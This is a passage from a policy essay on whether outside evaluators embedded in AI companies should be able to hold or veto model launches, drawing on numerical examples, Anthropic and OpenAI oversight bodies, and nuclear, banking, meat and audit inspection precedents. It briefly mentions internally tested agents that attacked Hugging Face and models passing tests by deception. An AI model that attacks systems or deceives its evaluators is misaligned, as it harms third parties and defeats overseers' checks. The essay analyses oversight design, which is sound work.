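| Impose a hold | Stop the launch for a limited time, such as ten days | The company can appeal or wait for the hold to expire |
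| Veto | Forbid the launch until the company fixes the flaw | Only someone outside the company, such as a court, an arbitrator or a regulator |

A hold is a temporary stop while someone examines a concern. A veto lets the evaluator forbid a decision, and the developer cannot override it alone. An evaluator with any weaker power can only try to persuade someone else to stop the launch.

An evaluator's weaker powers can still be useful. A company about to sell shares may worry more about a published warning than about a private complaint to directors who trust its managers. A written answer from the company records the decision and the reasons for it under an executive's name, and a court could later read it.

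METR can advise Anthropic and publish its findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access at OpenAI to a board committee. No agreement that the companies have described publicly lets an evaluator delay a decision. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's report on its first pilot at Anthropic describes no escalation process for cases where Anthropic refused to fix a flaw. METR didn't need such a process for the bug that Anthropic fixed within a day, but it might need one for a flaw that could delay a launch.

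Even a veto may not stop a determined company. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, warns that an agreement to pause is difficult to enforce in many countries, so a developer could break it and pay the contractual penalty. If a launch would earn $50 million and the penalty is $10 million, the company might well pay, though its reputation would suffer. A larger penalty would help, and so would software that blocks a release until the evaluator enters an approval key. Some government inspectors in other industries have the legal power to stop operations, which is harder for a company to evade.

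### When a developer would ignore an alarm

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate why a developer might go ahead despite a sound warning. Delaying a model costs 100. A disaster would cost society 10,000. Before any tests, there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it will cause a disaster unless the developer delays it and fixes the problem. The evaluator raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

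| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe models | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 16 in 114, or about 14%. After a clean result, it is 4 in 886, or about 0.5%.

If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, society loses p × 10,000 on average by going ahead and 100 by delaying, so it should delay when p is above 1%. The chance is well above 1% after an alarm and below 1% after a clean result. Without an evaluation, p would be 2%, so society should delay every model. A good evaluator therefore also benefits developers of safe models, because a clean result justifies going ahead.

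Now suppose that the developer would bear only 5% of the loss from a disaster, or 500, and other people would bear the rest. The developer would still bear the whole cost of a delay. Its expected loss from going ahead is p × 500, so it prefers to delay only if p is above 20%. At 14%, it ignores the alarm and goes ahead, even if it fully accepts the evaluator's finding.

Measures other than a veto could also lead the developer to delay. After an alarm, going ahead costs it about 70 on average (14% of 500), which is 30 less than delaying. Delaying would become the better choice if publishing the alarm would cost the developer more than 30 in lost customers, if a law made it pay for slightly more than 7% of the damage instead of 5%, or if its rivals paused too and this reduced the cost of delay to less than 70. But if the developer paid for only 1% of the damage, bad publicity would have to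 cost it about 86 to change its decision.

Real developers sometimes stop without being forced to, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused some of its work on Astra. Nobody knows the true costs or probabilities, and a developer whose executives care about other people may stop well below its financial threshold. But the hypothetical example shows why better information alone may not be enough.

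### Limits on a power to stop

A contract or law that lets an evaluator stop a developer has to specify which decisions it covers. A veto over releases would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes stopping the training and release of the dangerous model and similar ones, restricting access to similar models already on sale, and delaying publication of related research. This would prevent more harm than blocking a single release, but it would cost more and require a definition of "similar". To reduce the cost, the paper advises developers to have other projects ready to run on computers left idle by a pause, and to avoid promising release dates.

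The agreement also needs a trigger. A fixed trigger, such as a failed test, is easy to check, but developers may learn to build models that just pass. It also wouldn't cover a danger that nobody had thought to test for, or an engineer's warning that a manager had ignored. An evaluator that can act on its own judgment can respond to both, but the developer can't predict when it will. *Coordinated Pausing* calls choosing the threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of its scheme. A pause is so disruptive that it should be rare, but if the threshold is too high, dangerous models will get through.

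An evaluator's power also depends on how certain it must be before acting. Civil courts often ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the example, an evaluator held to this standard could not act on an alarm, because the model would still have an 86% chance of being safe. It makes more sense to let an evaluator impose a short hold based on fairly weak evidence and to require stronger evidence for a longer one.

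A time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken hold, but someone has to decide what happens when it expires. If the launch goes ahead automatically, managers can give vague answers and wait. If it stays blocked until the evaluator is satisfied, the hold has become a veto. One compromise is a ten-day hold that continues past ten days only if the company has failed to provide evidence the evaluator requested. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one version of its scheme in which developers need the auditor's permission to resume, and suggests that a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing may make sense.

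The company should be able to appeal to someone who can decide quickly. A court might take months, whereas a panel of experts chosen in advance could rule within days. The launch would have to stay on hold during the appeal, or the company could get around the evaluator every time by appealing and launching before the ruling.

Finally, the agreement must settle who pays for mistakes. If the evaluator in the example had to compensate the developer for delaying safe models, each alarm would cost it about 86 on average, and it would soon stop raising them. Charnock and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a promise that the developer won't take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The same protection could cover a hold that turns out to be unnecessary, but it should not cover an evaluator who invented evidence or stopped one company as a favour to another.

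### Objections to a veto

One objection to a veto is that it would block many safe models. In the example, 98 of the 114 alarms are false, so the evaluator would delay about six safe models for each dangerous one it stopped. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that pauses could cost developers millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, and customers would have to wait for useful products.

With these numbers, the false alarms are worth accepting. The 98 unnecessary delays cause a total loss of 9,800, while the 16 disasters that the evaluator prevents would have caused a loss of 160,000. But this result depends heavily on how likely a model is to be dangerous before testing. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, an alarm would raise the chance of danger to just 0.8%. That is below society's 1% threshold, so society should let the model go ahead. METR has repeatedly judged the catastrophic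 risk from Anthropic's models to be very low. If that is right, an evaluator would need much more accurate tests before its alarms could justify a veto.

A short hold could give the evaluator time to check an alarm. Suppose that a hold costs only 10 and the evaluator runs a second test, equally accurate and with independent errors. Another alarm would raise the chance of danger from 14% to about 57%. This is above the developer's own threshold of 20%, so it would now choose to delay. If the second result is clean, the chance falls to about 3.5%, and the developer goes ahead. Out of 1,000 models, starting again from a 2% chance of danger:

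| Evaluator's power | Disasters | Safe models that face a full delay | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 20 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Short hold for a second test, after which the developer decides | About 7 | About 10 | About 75,000 |
| Veto after one alarm | 4 | 98 | About 51,000 |

The short hold prevents most of the disasters with far fewer long delays, though the veto still leaves society better off overall because disasters do so much damage. But the second test may be less useful in practice, because a model that passes one test by deception may well pass the next the same way, and two tests with the same flaw could raise the same false alarm.

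A veto could also make it less clear who is responsible. After a disaster, executives could argue that the evaluator must have thought the model was safe, since it could have stopped the launch. Evaluators have good reason to fear this, since METR has already had to deny that it audited GPT-4. The contract could state that the absence of a veto is not approval and that the developer remains liable for its decisions. This should help in court, but engineers may still check their own work less carefully if they expect the evaluator to catch mistakes. A hold reduces this problem because the company has to decide again whether to launch once the hold ends.

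Directors may object that their legal duty to run the company prevents them from giving an outsider a veto over important decisions. Shareholders who lost money through a mistaken veto might also sue the directors who had agreed to it. However, companies often sign contracts that limit their future choices, such as a loan agreement that forbids them to sell a factory without the bank's consent. A veto limited to a few catastrophic risks would be easier to defend than one over every launch. A law requiring the veto would largely remove the difficulty, because directors would have to obey it.

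OpenAI's directors have more freedom than most to accept a safety veto. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the company's charter requires directors to consider only its mission when they decide safety and security matters. OpenAI defines this mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so an investor would find it harder to argue that they should have rejected a safety veto to protect profits.

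A veto would also put the evaluator under more pressure. A company might try much harder to influence someone who can block a billion-dollar product than someone who can only write a critical report. Investors might threaten to sue, and politicians who want their country to win the AI race might call the evaluator unpatriotic. The evaluator would be harder to intimidate with a guaranteed term and legal protection, and if several people, some of them based outside the company, made the decision.

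A veto's effect on what staff tell the evaluator is harder to solve. An engineer who already hesitates to speak has even more reason to keep quiet if one remark could stop a launch that colleagues have worked on for a year. A contract that requires the company to hand over documents can't make an engineer volunteer a doubt. If staff became much less open, the evaluator might stop fewer dangerous models with a veto than it could by giving good advice.

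A veto may also change who gets the job, because a developer might welcome a very critical adviser but avoid giving that person a veto. Suppose it gives the veto to a lenient evaluator who raises the alarm for only 20% of dangerous models. This evaluator would stop 4 of the 20 dangerous models in the example. A more critical adviser without a veto would raise the alarm for 16 of them. If the developer followed that advice half the time, 8 would be stopped, twice as many as with the lenient evaluator.

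This objection assumes that the developer appoints the evaluator. If a regulator or an independent fund made the choice, perhaps at random from a list of qualified candidates, the developer could not pick a lenient evaluator. A voluntary veto is therefore probably worth much less than it sounds when the developer chooses who holds it.

### Who should be able to stop a model?

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be able to escalate concerns, but do not propose giving them a veto. A senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would receive the evaluator's findings and be formally accountable for the response. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this person may have reason to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive remedy. The evaluator could therefore take serious or unresolved concerns to the board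 or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government.

Developers are more likely to voluntarily let evaluators raise concerns with an oversight body, and this arrangement leaves developers responsible for their decisions. But it only works if the body is independent and can compel action. Charnock and colleagues don't specify how serious a concern must be to reach the body. They also note that evaluators who visit occasionally might not learn until their next visit whether the developer acted.

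Escalation can also take too long. In the opening example, the evaluator has four days. The safety officer might spend two of them on the problem, and the directors might not meet until the following week. By then, the engineers would have the agents. Each level would need a deadline, and the launch would have to wait until someone had answered.

Leicht wants evaluators inside the companies to have a direct line to government but little authority of their own. If they saw an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would call an official who could intervene. Officials could also ask them to investigate an incident or check whether a developer had kept its promises. Leicht thinks placing government staff inside companies would be too intrusive, so he wants a separate organisation between officials and the developers' secrets. The government would still have to make its own decision each time it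 wanted a developer to change course.

Leicht thinks this could start soon, with little more than a phone call from the White House. But such an informal arrangement would have no standard of proof or appeal process, so an official could ignore a warning about a favoured company, or use a weak one to punish a company that had criticised the president. Leicht concedes that the arrangement is "objectionable" and would prefer a law, but he doubts that Congress would pass one in time.

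Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, proposed a law of this kind for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. After compulsory outside tests, the government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model whose risks it found unacceptable, or reverse a release. The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, but only the government could block the model.

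Amodei would limit this power to the four risks that the tests cover, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits address some of the objections to government by phone call. However, the proposal concerns deployment. If deployment means only release to customers, officials could not use the power to stop an agent from doing harm inside the company.

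Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this argument, warning of regulatory capture, in which rules protect established companies at the expense of the public or competition. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps cheaper generic drugs off the market. It especially objects to restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

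A threshold based on computing power would exempt small developers, but not a newcomer trying to train a model as large as Anthropic's. A long assessment would hurt that newcomer more than an established company, since the newcomer might have no other product to sell in the meantime. Open models are still a good reason to test before release, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, as it could withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Public funding for the tests and strict deadlines for evaluators could reduce the burden on newcomers.

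On 12 June, two days after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* called this a recall. The government could therefore already restrict a model without the testing system that Amodei wanted. Leicht lists further export controls on models among the ways officials might overreact to an incident. Regular reports from evaluators might help officials choose a narrower measure.

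*Coordinated Pausing* gives a private evaluator more power than any of these proposals. In one version, several developers sign agreements with the same auditor. If a model fails the auditor's tests, its developer must pause, and so must any others working on similar models. All of them need the auditor's permission to resume. This reduces the advantage that rivals would gain from one company's pause. But the paper acknowledges that developers may hesitate to give one auditor so much power, especially if it has to make subjective judgments. If developers used different auditors, a company that was falling behind might want its own auditor to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

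### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

A developer can also promise to stop itself. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

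A serious argument for the change is that a pause by Anthropic may do little to prevent a disaster if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. Suppose, in the example, there is a 95% chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Stopping Anthropic's model would then prevent only 5% of the expected loss, and society's threshold for stopping it would rise from 1% to 20%. So Anthropic would be right to go ahead after an alarm that indicated a 14% risk.

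But the rival has to be very likely to cause the same harm. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is only 2%, and Anthropic should stop. A company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to overestimate how dangerous its rivals are and how little its own pause would achieve. If every developer reasons this way, none will stop. An embedded evaluator could at least check whether the company had good evidence that its rivals were so close.

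Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it did pause some training around the start of September 2026. But the change shows how weak a promise is when a company can rewrite it on its own. A contract or law that gave outsiders the power to stop a launch would be harder to abandon. The argument about rivals applies here too, since a veto over Anthropic alone would achieve less than the same rule for every frontier developer.

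### The oversight bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI

Charnock and colleagues name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as bodies that could receive serious concerns from evaluators. The two bodies have very different powers.

Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The Trust therefore influences decisions about a particular model indirectly. It can elect directors who take safety seriously, and they can overrule or replace the chief executive. But Anthropic's public description of the Trust does not include a right to approve or block individual launches. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. An evaluator who warned the Trust might influence the company's leadership over the following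 years, but would probably need to persuade the directors themselves to stop an imminent launch.

OpenAI's committee has more direct power. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain explains that when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they obtained a commitment that the committee could require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release. The committee is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions.

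Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted when the committee exercised its authority. His testimony is better evidence of an overseer affecting release dates than any published assessment by an external evaluator. But he did not give details of the two formal requests, and as far as the public knows, the committee has not had to overrule managers who refused to back down.

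The committee's independence is also in doubt. In September 2026, when *Not For Private Gain* appeared, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. *Not For Private Gain* asks the company to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public.

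The committee's members work part-time, and in September there was no public evidence that they had their own staff. They can hardly stop a danger they don't know about. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the tests that later led to the attack on Hugging Face, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about this before the attack.

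Embedded evaluators could help with this problem because they can find things out, though they cannot stop a launch. OpenAI could agree that whenever an evaluator sent the committee a serious concern, the launch or test would be paused until the committee answered in writing, for at most ten days. The committee would make the final decision, so the directors would keep their responsibility, and a false alarm would delay a launch or test by no more than ten days. Evaluators would have to explain their reasons, which would discourage frivolous holds. The committee's members would still need to be willing to block a launch that their colleagues on the company's board wanted.

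## Government inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The largest US banks have permanent on-site teams of examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A meat plant can't slaughter cattle for interstate sale without an inspector present, usually from the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service. Charnock and colleagues cite laws behind all three arrangements as precedents for on-site work at AI companies.

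The firms can't dismiss these inspectors or bargain over what they may see, but most of the inspectors can't stop an activity without persuading someone else.

| | Nuclear plants | Largest banks | Meat plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Usually at least two full-time residents at each site, plus visiting specialists | Permanent teams, sometimes of dozens | On the line throughout slaughter; at least one visit per shift where plants only process meat |
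| Who pays | Plant owners, through fees to the NRC | Banks, through fees to the OCC; the Federal Reserve mostly uses its own income | Taxpayers, except for overtime |
| Longest stay at one site | Seven years | About five years for the head of an OCC team | The law sets no limit |
| What the public sees | Most inspection reports | Formal orders, but no ratings or examination reports | Quarterly enforcement reports and some data on individual plants |
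| What an inspector can stop personally | Nothing | Nothing | An animal, a machine or the whole line |
| What the agency can stop | The reactor | A bank's growth, a line of business or the bank itself | The whole plant |

In all three industries, the firm has no say over the inspector's salary. The NRC and the OCC depend on fees from the firms they oversee, but a nuclear plant or bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a report.

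### Rights of access

Under the nuclear rule, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, the plant's owner must provide an office for inspectors. FindLaw's copy of the rule suggests 250 square feet, and the NRC version in force in 2009 requires "both visual and acoustic privacy". Inspectors also get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and complied with security and radiation controls.

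The NRC said it chose this wording on the advice of people who commented on a draft. Nuclear regulation therefore included access parity decades before Charnock and colleagues recommended it for AI evaluators. Another clause forbids plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Separate rules let inspectors talk to workers privately and prohibit the owner from punishing a worker who reports a problem to the NRC. OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo's conversations with employees would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

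Bank examiners have wider rights to ask questions. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, OCC examiners can investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Lying to them can be a crime. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems, which lets them search records without changing them. An AI company could easily copy this arrangement.

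In meat plants, inspection is part of production. Under 21 U.S.C. 603, inspectors examine live animals before slaughter, and a neighbouring section requires them to examine the carcasses afterwards. They examine every animal, which is possible because a carcass takes seconds to check and many faults are visible. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners can check only a sample of the activity around them.

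### Power to stop work

A meat inspector who finds a filthy machine can, without asking a superior, tag it to forbid its use or stop the line. The company can appeal up the inspector's chain of command. For a longer closure, the agency suspends inspection, and the plant has to stop because it can't legally sell meat without the federal inspection mark.

The power is broad, but each use of it tends to cost the company little. Cleaning a machine might take an hour, and both the inspector and the company can see when it is clean. Stopping a reactor costs far more, and the evidence is often disputed.

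An NRC resident inspector can't order a shutdown. The reactor's licence requires the operators to shut it down under certain conditions, such as a leak above a stated rate, and the inspector can point out when the plant has met one of them. If the owner refuses to shut down, the NRC can issue an order that takes effect immediately. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

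Bank examiners can record a "matter requiring attention", which the bank is supposed to fix, but their agency must decide whether to take a stronger measure. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted until 2025. Wells Fargo could continue its existing business, so the Federal Reserve could keep up the pressure without closing a bank that millions of people used. A comparable order to an AI developer might let the 50 engineers already using a new model continue, but forbid the company to give anyone else access until it had repaired its monitoring.

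### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

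The corrosion had been developing for years while NRC inspectors worked at Davis-Besse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the inspectors had known about some of the signs. Boric acid had built up on equipment, and rust was clogging air filters so fast that staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. The inspectors didn't realise what this meant. The NRC considered the plant a good performer and didn't regard boric acid corrosion as an urgent danger.

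FirstEnergy, the owner, made the problem harder to find by giving the NRC false information about its past inspections of the lid. In a 2006 agreement to avoid prosecution, its nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. But the inspectors had the right to see the plant's records, so they could have checked the company's account against its own photographs and videotapes of the lid.

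The NRC also failed to act on a warning it did understand. In August 2001, after cracks appeared in nozzles at similar plants, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised and let it run until 16 February.

The NRC's inspector general later concluded that what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the agency. Staff had in effect demanded absolute proof that the plant was unsafe, although the rules allowed a shutdown order if there was no reasonable assurance that it was safe. Staff could hardly get that proof without inspecting the nozzles, which required the shutdown they were reluctant to order.

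The failure to recognise the signs did more harm, because it lasted for years while the compromise lasted about six weeks. But the compromise is the more troubling precedent for a dispute over an AI launch, because the agency had legal authority, its own staff on site and a drafted order, and still gave way when stopping would be expensive.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits that customers could withdraw at any time and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023, frightened customers withdrew $42 billion, and they were ready to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) ranks it as the third-largest bank failure in US history by asset size, unadjusted for inflation.

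Because the bank had a state charter, the Federal Reserve supervised it under laws other than 12 U.S.C. 481. In April 2023, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the bank's failure. It found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. They had given its management satisfactory ratings even though its risk controls hadn't kept up with its growth.

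Yet supervisors already had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks. In 2021, examiners criticised its plans for coping with sudden withdrawals. In 2022, they downgraded the bank and started preparing an agreement that would require it to fix its weaknesses, but they still hadn't finished it when the bank failed in March 2023.

According to the review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Supervisory staff numbers had fallen by 3% since 2016, while the banking industry's assets had grown by 37%. The review partly blamed policies of Barr's predecessor. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a small group of staff had prepared it under Barr's sole direction. Her criticism is a reason for caution about who deserved the blame, but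 the 31 findings and the unfinished agreement are documented.

Supervisors of the bank and of Davis-Besse had come to demand more proof before acting, even though waiting for it was dangerous. Managers at an AI company could likewise demand proof that an agent would cause a disaster, which an evaluator inside the company may be unable to provide until the disaster happens.

### Seeing a problem and acting on it

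In an example with invented numbers, inspectors notice 80% of serious problems and their agency acts in time on half of those, which prevents 40% of the harm. If the inspectors noticed every problem, that would rise to 50%. If the agency instead acted in time on 90% of the problems they notice now, it would rise to 72%. Better access would therefore do less good than faster action in this case, but the reverse would be true if inspectors noticed very little.

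In 2008 an undercover investigator for the Humane Society, working as an employee at the Hallmark/Westland meat plant in California, released video of workers forcing sick cattle to stand so that they could go to slaughter. Government inspectors were at the plant every working day. Cattle that collapse have a higher risk of mad cow disease, and the plant hadn't always called the government vet when an animal collapsed after passing inspection. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef. The investigator had filmed abuse that the inspectors missed, which is a strong argument for protecting AI company staff who want to talk to an evaluator.

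Inspectors at the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, recorded 69 violations in the year before the plant suspended production in 2024, including mould, insects and leaking water. An outbreak of listeria from the plant's meat killed ten people. The inspectors had the power to stop work themselves, but they likely failed to prevent the outbreak because they dealt with each violation separately. The company could clean a dirty machine and start it again, and nobody treated the 69 reports together as grounds for closing the plant.

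The quick repairs at AI companies carry a similar risk. If evaluators kept finding new gaps in a company's monitoring, someone would have to ask why, and whether the company should keep using its most capable agents in the meantime. It would help to number every finding, give it a deadline, and agree in advance how many overdue findings would trigger limits on the company's internal use of its models.

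### Measured effects of bank supervision

A few notorious failures can't show whether inspectors do good overall, because the disasters they prevent rarely make the news. Comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would also mislead. Examiners give troubled banks more attention, so supervision could appear to cause the trouble.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that got different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The Fed gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank might get it in one district but not in another. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and they didn't grow more slowly or make less profit.

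In 1983, a supervisory office for savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its staff. Kandrac and Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), found that the lenders the office oversaw then took more risks and were more likely to fail, at considerable public expense.

The result of an examination also depends on how strict the examiner is. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Both examined the same banks, so the difference probably came from the supervisors. An AI developer with a single embedded evaluator could likewise get a much better or worse report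 than it would from another team.

Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises research on the effects of bank supervision. Examinations make banks admit losses sooner, and formal enforcement restrains their risk-taking and payments to shareholders. Supervisors typically identify a troubled bank before it fails, and stricter ones close it sooner, which reduces the cost to the government's deposit insurance fund. Supervision also tightens credit, so some borrowers don't get loans. Examiners' ratings mostly reflect public data but add some information that isn't public, and they are more informative when examiners work on site.

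These results support putting evaluators inside AI companies, but they come from supervisors backed by an agency's powers, so they can't show how much examiners would achieve if banks were free to ignore them.

### Anthropic's comparison with banks

When Anthropic gave METR's team access in October 2026, the company compared the arrangement to permanent inspectors in the largest banks, UA.News reports. The comparison fits METR's ongoing work in Anthropic's offices fairly well. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, much as a bank examiner shouldn't own shares in the bank.

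Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that the analogy "works against" Anthropic, partly because bank examiners rotate and have decades of established procedure. He doubted that six people could audit such a company, and he wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

He is right about procedure, but team size is a weaker objection. Anthropic is much smaller than a giant bank, and large teams miss things too. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the traders' unit out of some of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC hadn't pressed for the missing information.

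A much larger difference is what happens when a company refuses access or ignores a warning. A bank that refuses access to its examiners breaks the law and could face fines or lose its charter. If Anthropic refused access to METR, METR could complain publicly and perhaps claim a breach of contract. METR also has no equivalent of the banking agency, which an examiner can ask for an order when a bank ignores a warning.

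Examiners also have settled standards. The CAMELS system scores a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, as Basis Point Insight's *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* explains. The article acknowledges that the system needs modernising, but warns that supervisors would miss early signs of trouble if their work became a mechanical exercise. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital ratios, for example, looked healthy because the rules let it leave out the losses on its bonds. AI evaluators have no agreed minimum even for the share of agent activity that a company should monitor. They need such standards, as well as permission to investigate risks that the standards miss.

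METR has an important advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings. The public couldn't read the examiners' findings about Silicon Valley Bank before the bank failed. Banks have a special reason for this secrecy, since a published warning could itself cause a failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. A warning about an AI company's monitoring could help a hacker or hurt the share price, but it wouldn't normally make the monitoring worse. The banking precedent is therefore a poor argument for keeping evaluators' conclusions secret.

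Governments also have a direct financial interest in supervising banks. Conti-Brown, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, describes supervision as a division of labour in which the bank manages its everyday risks and the government, which has in effect guaranteed the financial system, controls the risk that remains. No government has promised to pay for the damage an AI model does. The public would still suffer much of the damage from an AI disaster, so it has a similar reason to want supervision, but there is no insurance fund whose losses would push officials to act early.

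In a Wall Street Journal commentary, Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) proposed closing these gaps with a government supervisor for AI. They argue that bank supervision suits businesses that are too complex for fixed rules alone, too important to leave to the market, and too changeable for a single approval. Industry fees could pay for the supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be protected from everyday political pressure. Their paper *Supervising Risk* (2026) also looks to supervision as a way to oversee AI.

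*Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes the commentary and objects that examiners failed to notice that banks such as First Republic were borrowing short-term and lending long-term. The record at Silicon Valley Bank only partly supports this objection, because supervisors there had noticed serious weaknesses but acted too slowly. That delay is still a good reason not to expect a new agency to act in time merely because it has the power.

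The blogger also warns that officials leak, and that Chinese spies have repeatedly broken into government systems. This is a more serious problem for AI than for banking, because a supervisor of several developers could collect all their training methods in one place, where a thief could steal far more than from any single company. The supervisor could reduce this risk by having its staff examine technical records on each company's own computers and take away only their conclusions.

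Another objection is that experts should advise elected officials, not make decisions themselves. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, concedes that supervisors sometimes hold real power with limited accountability, but argues that they often use it effectively. Conti-Brown and Werbach would answer the objection by making the leaders removable. That gives voters some control, but a president who wanted a model released could then dismiss the person holding it back.

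## Private auditors, delegated certifiers and corporate monitors

Private accountants audit public companies, and aircraft makers' own employees certify parts of new aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When a company settles a criminal case, prosecutors sometimes require it to accept an outside monitor, usually a lawyer or consultant. These overseers resemble AI evaluators more than bank examiners do, because they aren't government employees and often depend on the company they oversee.

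| | Financial audit | Delegated certification | Corporate monitorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer | A committee of the company's independent directors | The manufacturer, now with the FAA's approval | Prosecutors, usually from the company's list of candidates |
| Who pays | The company | The manufacturer | The company |
| What the overseer sees | Accounts, contracts, records and staff | Designs and tests that the FAA has delegated | Documents, sites and staff covered by the settlement |
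| Who receives the findings | Directors and shareholders | The FAA, through the manufacturer's certification unit | Prosecutors and the company |
| What follows if the company ignores them | An unfavourable opinion, which can keep the company from selling shares | The FAA can refuse approval, if it hears of the problem | Prosecutors can extend the monitorship or bring charges |

### Financial audit after Enron

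An audit firm tests a sample of a company's records and gives an opinion on the accounts that the company's managers have prepared. Before it collapsed in 2001, Enron was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues note that the consulting left Andersen auditing work it had helped design.

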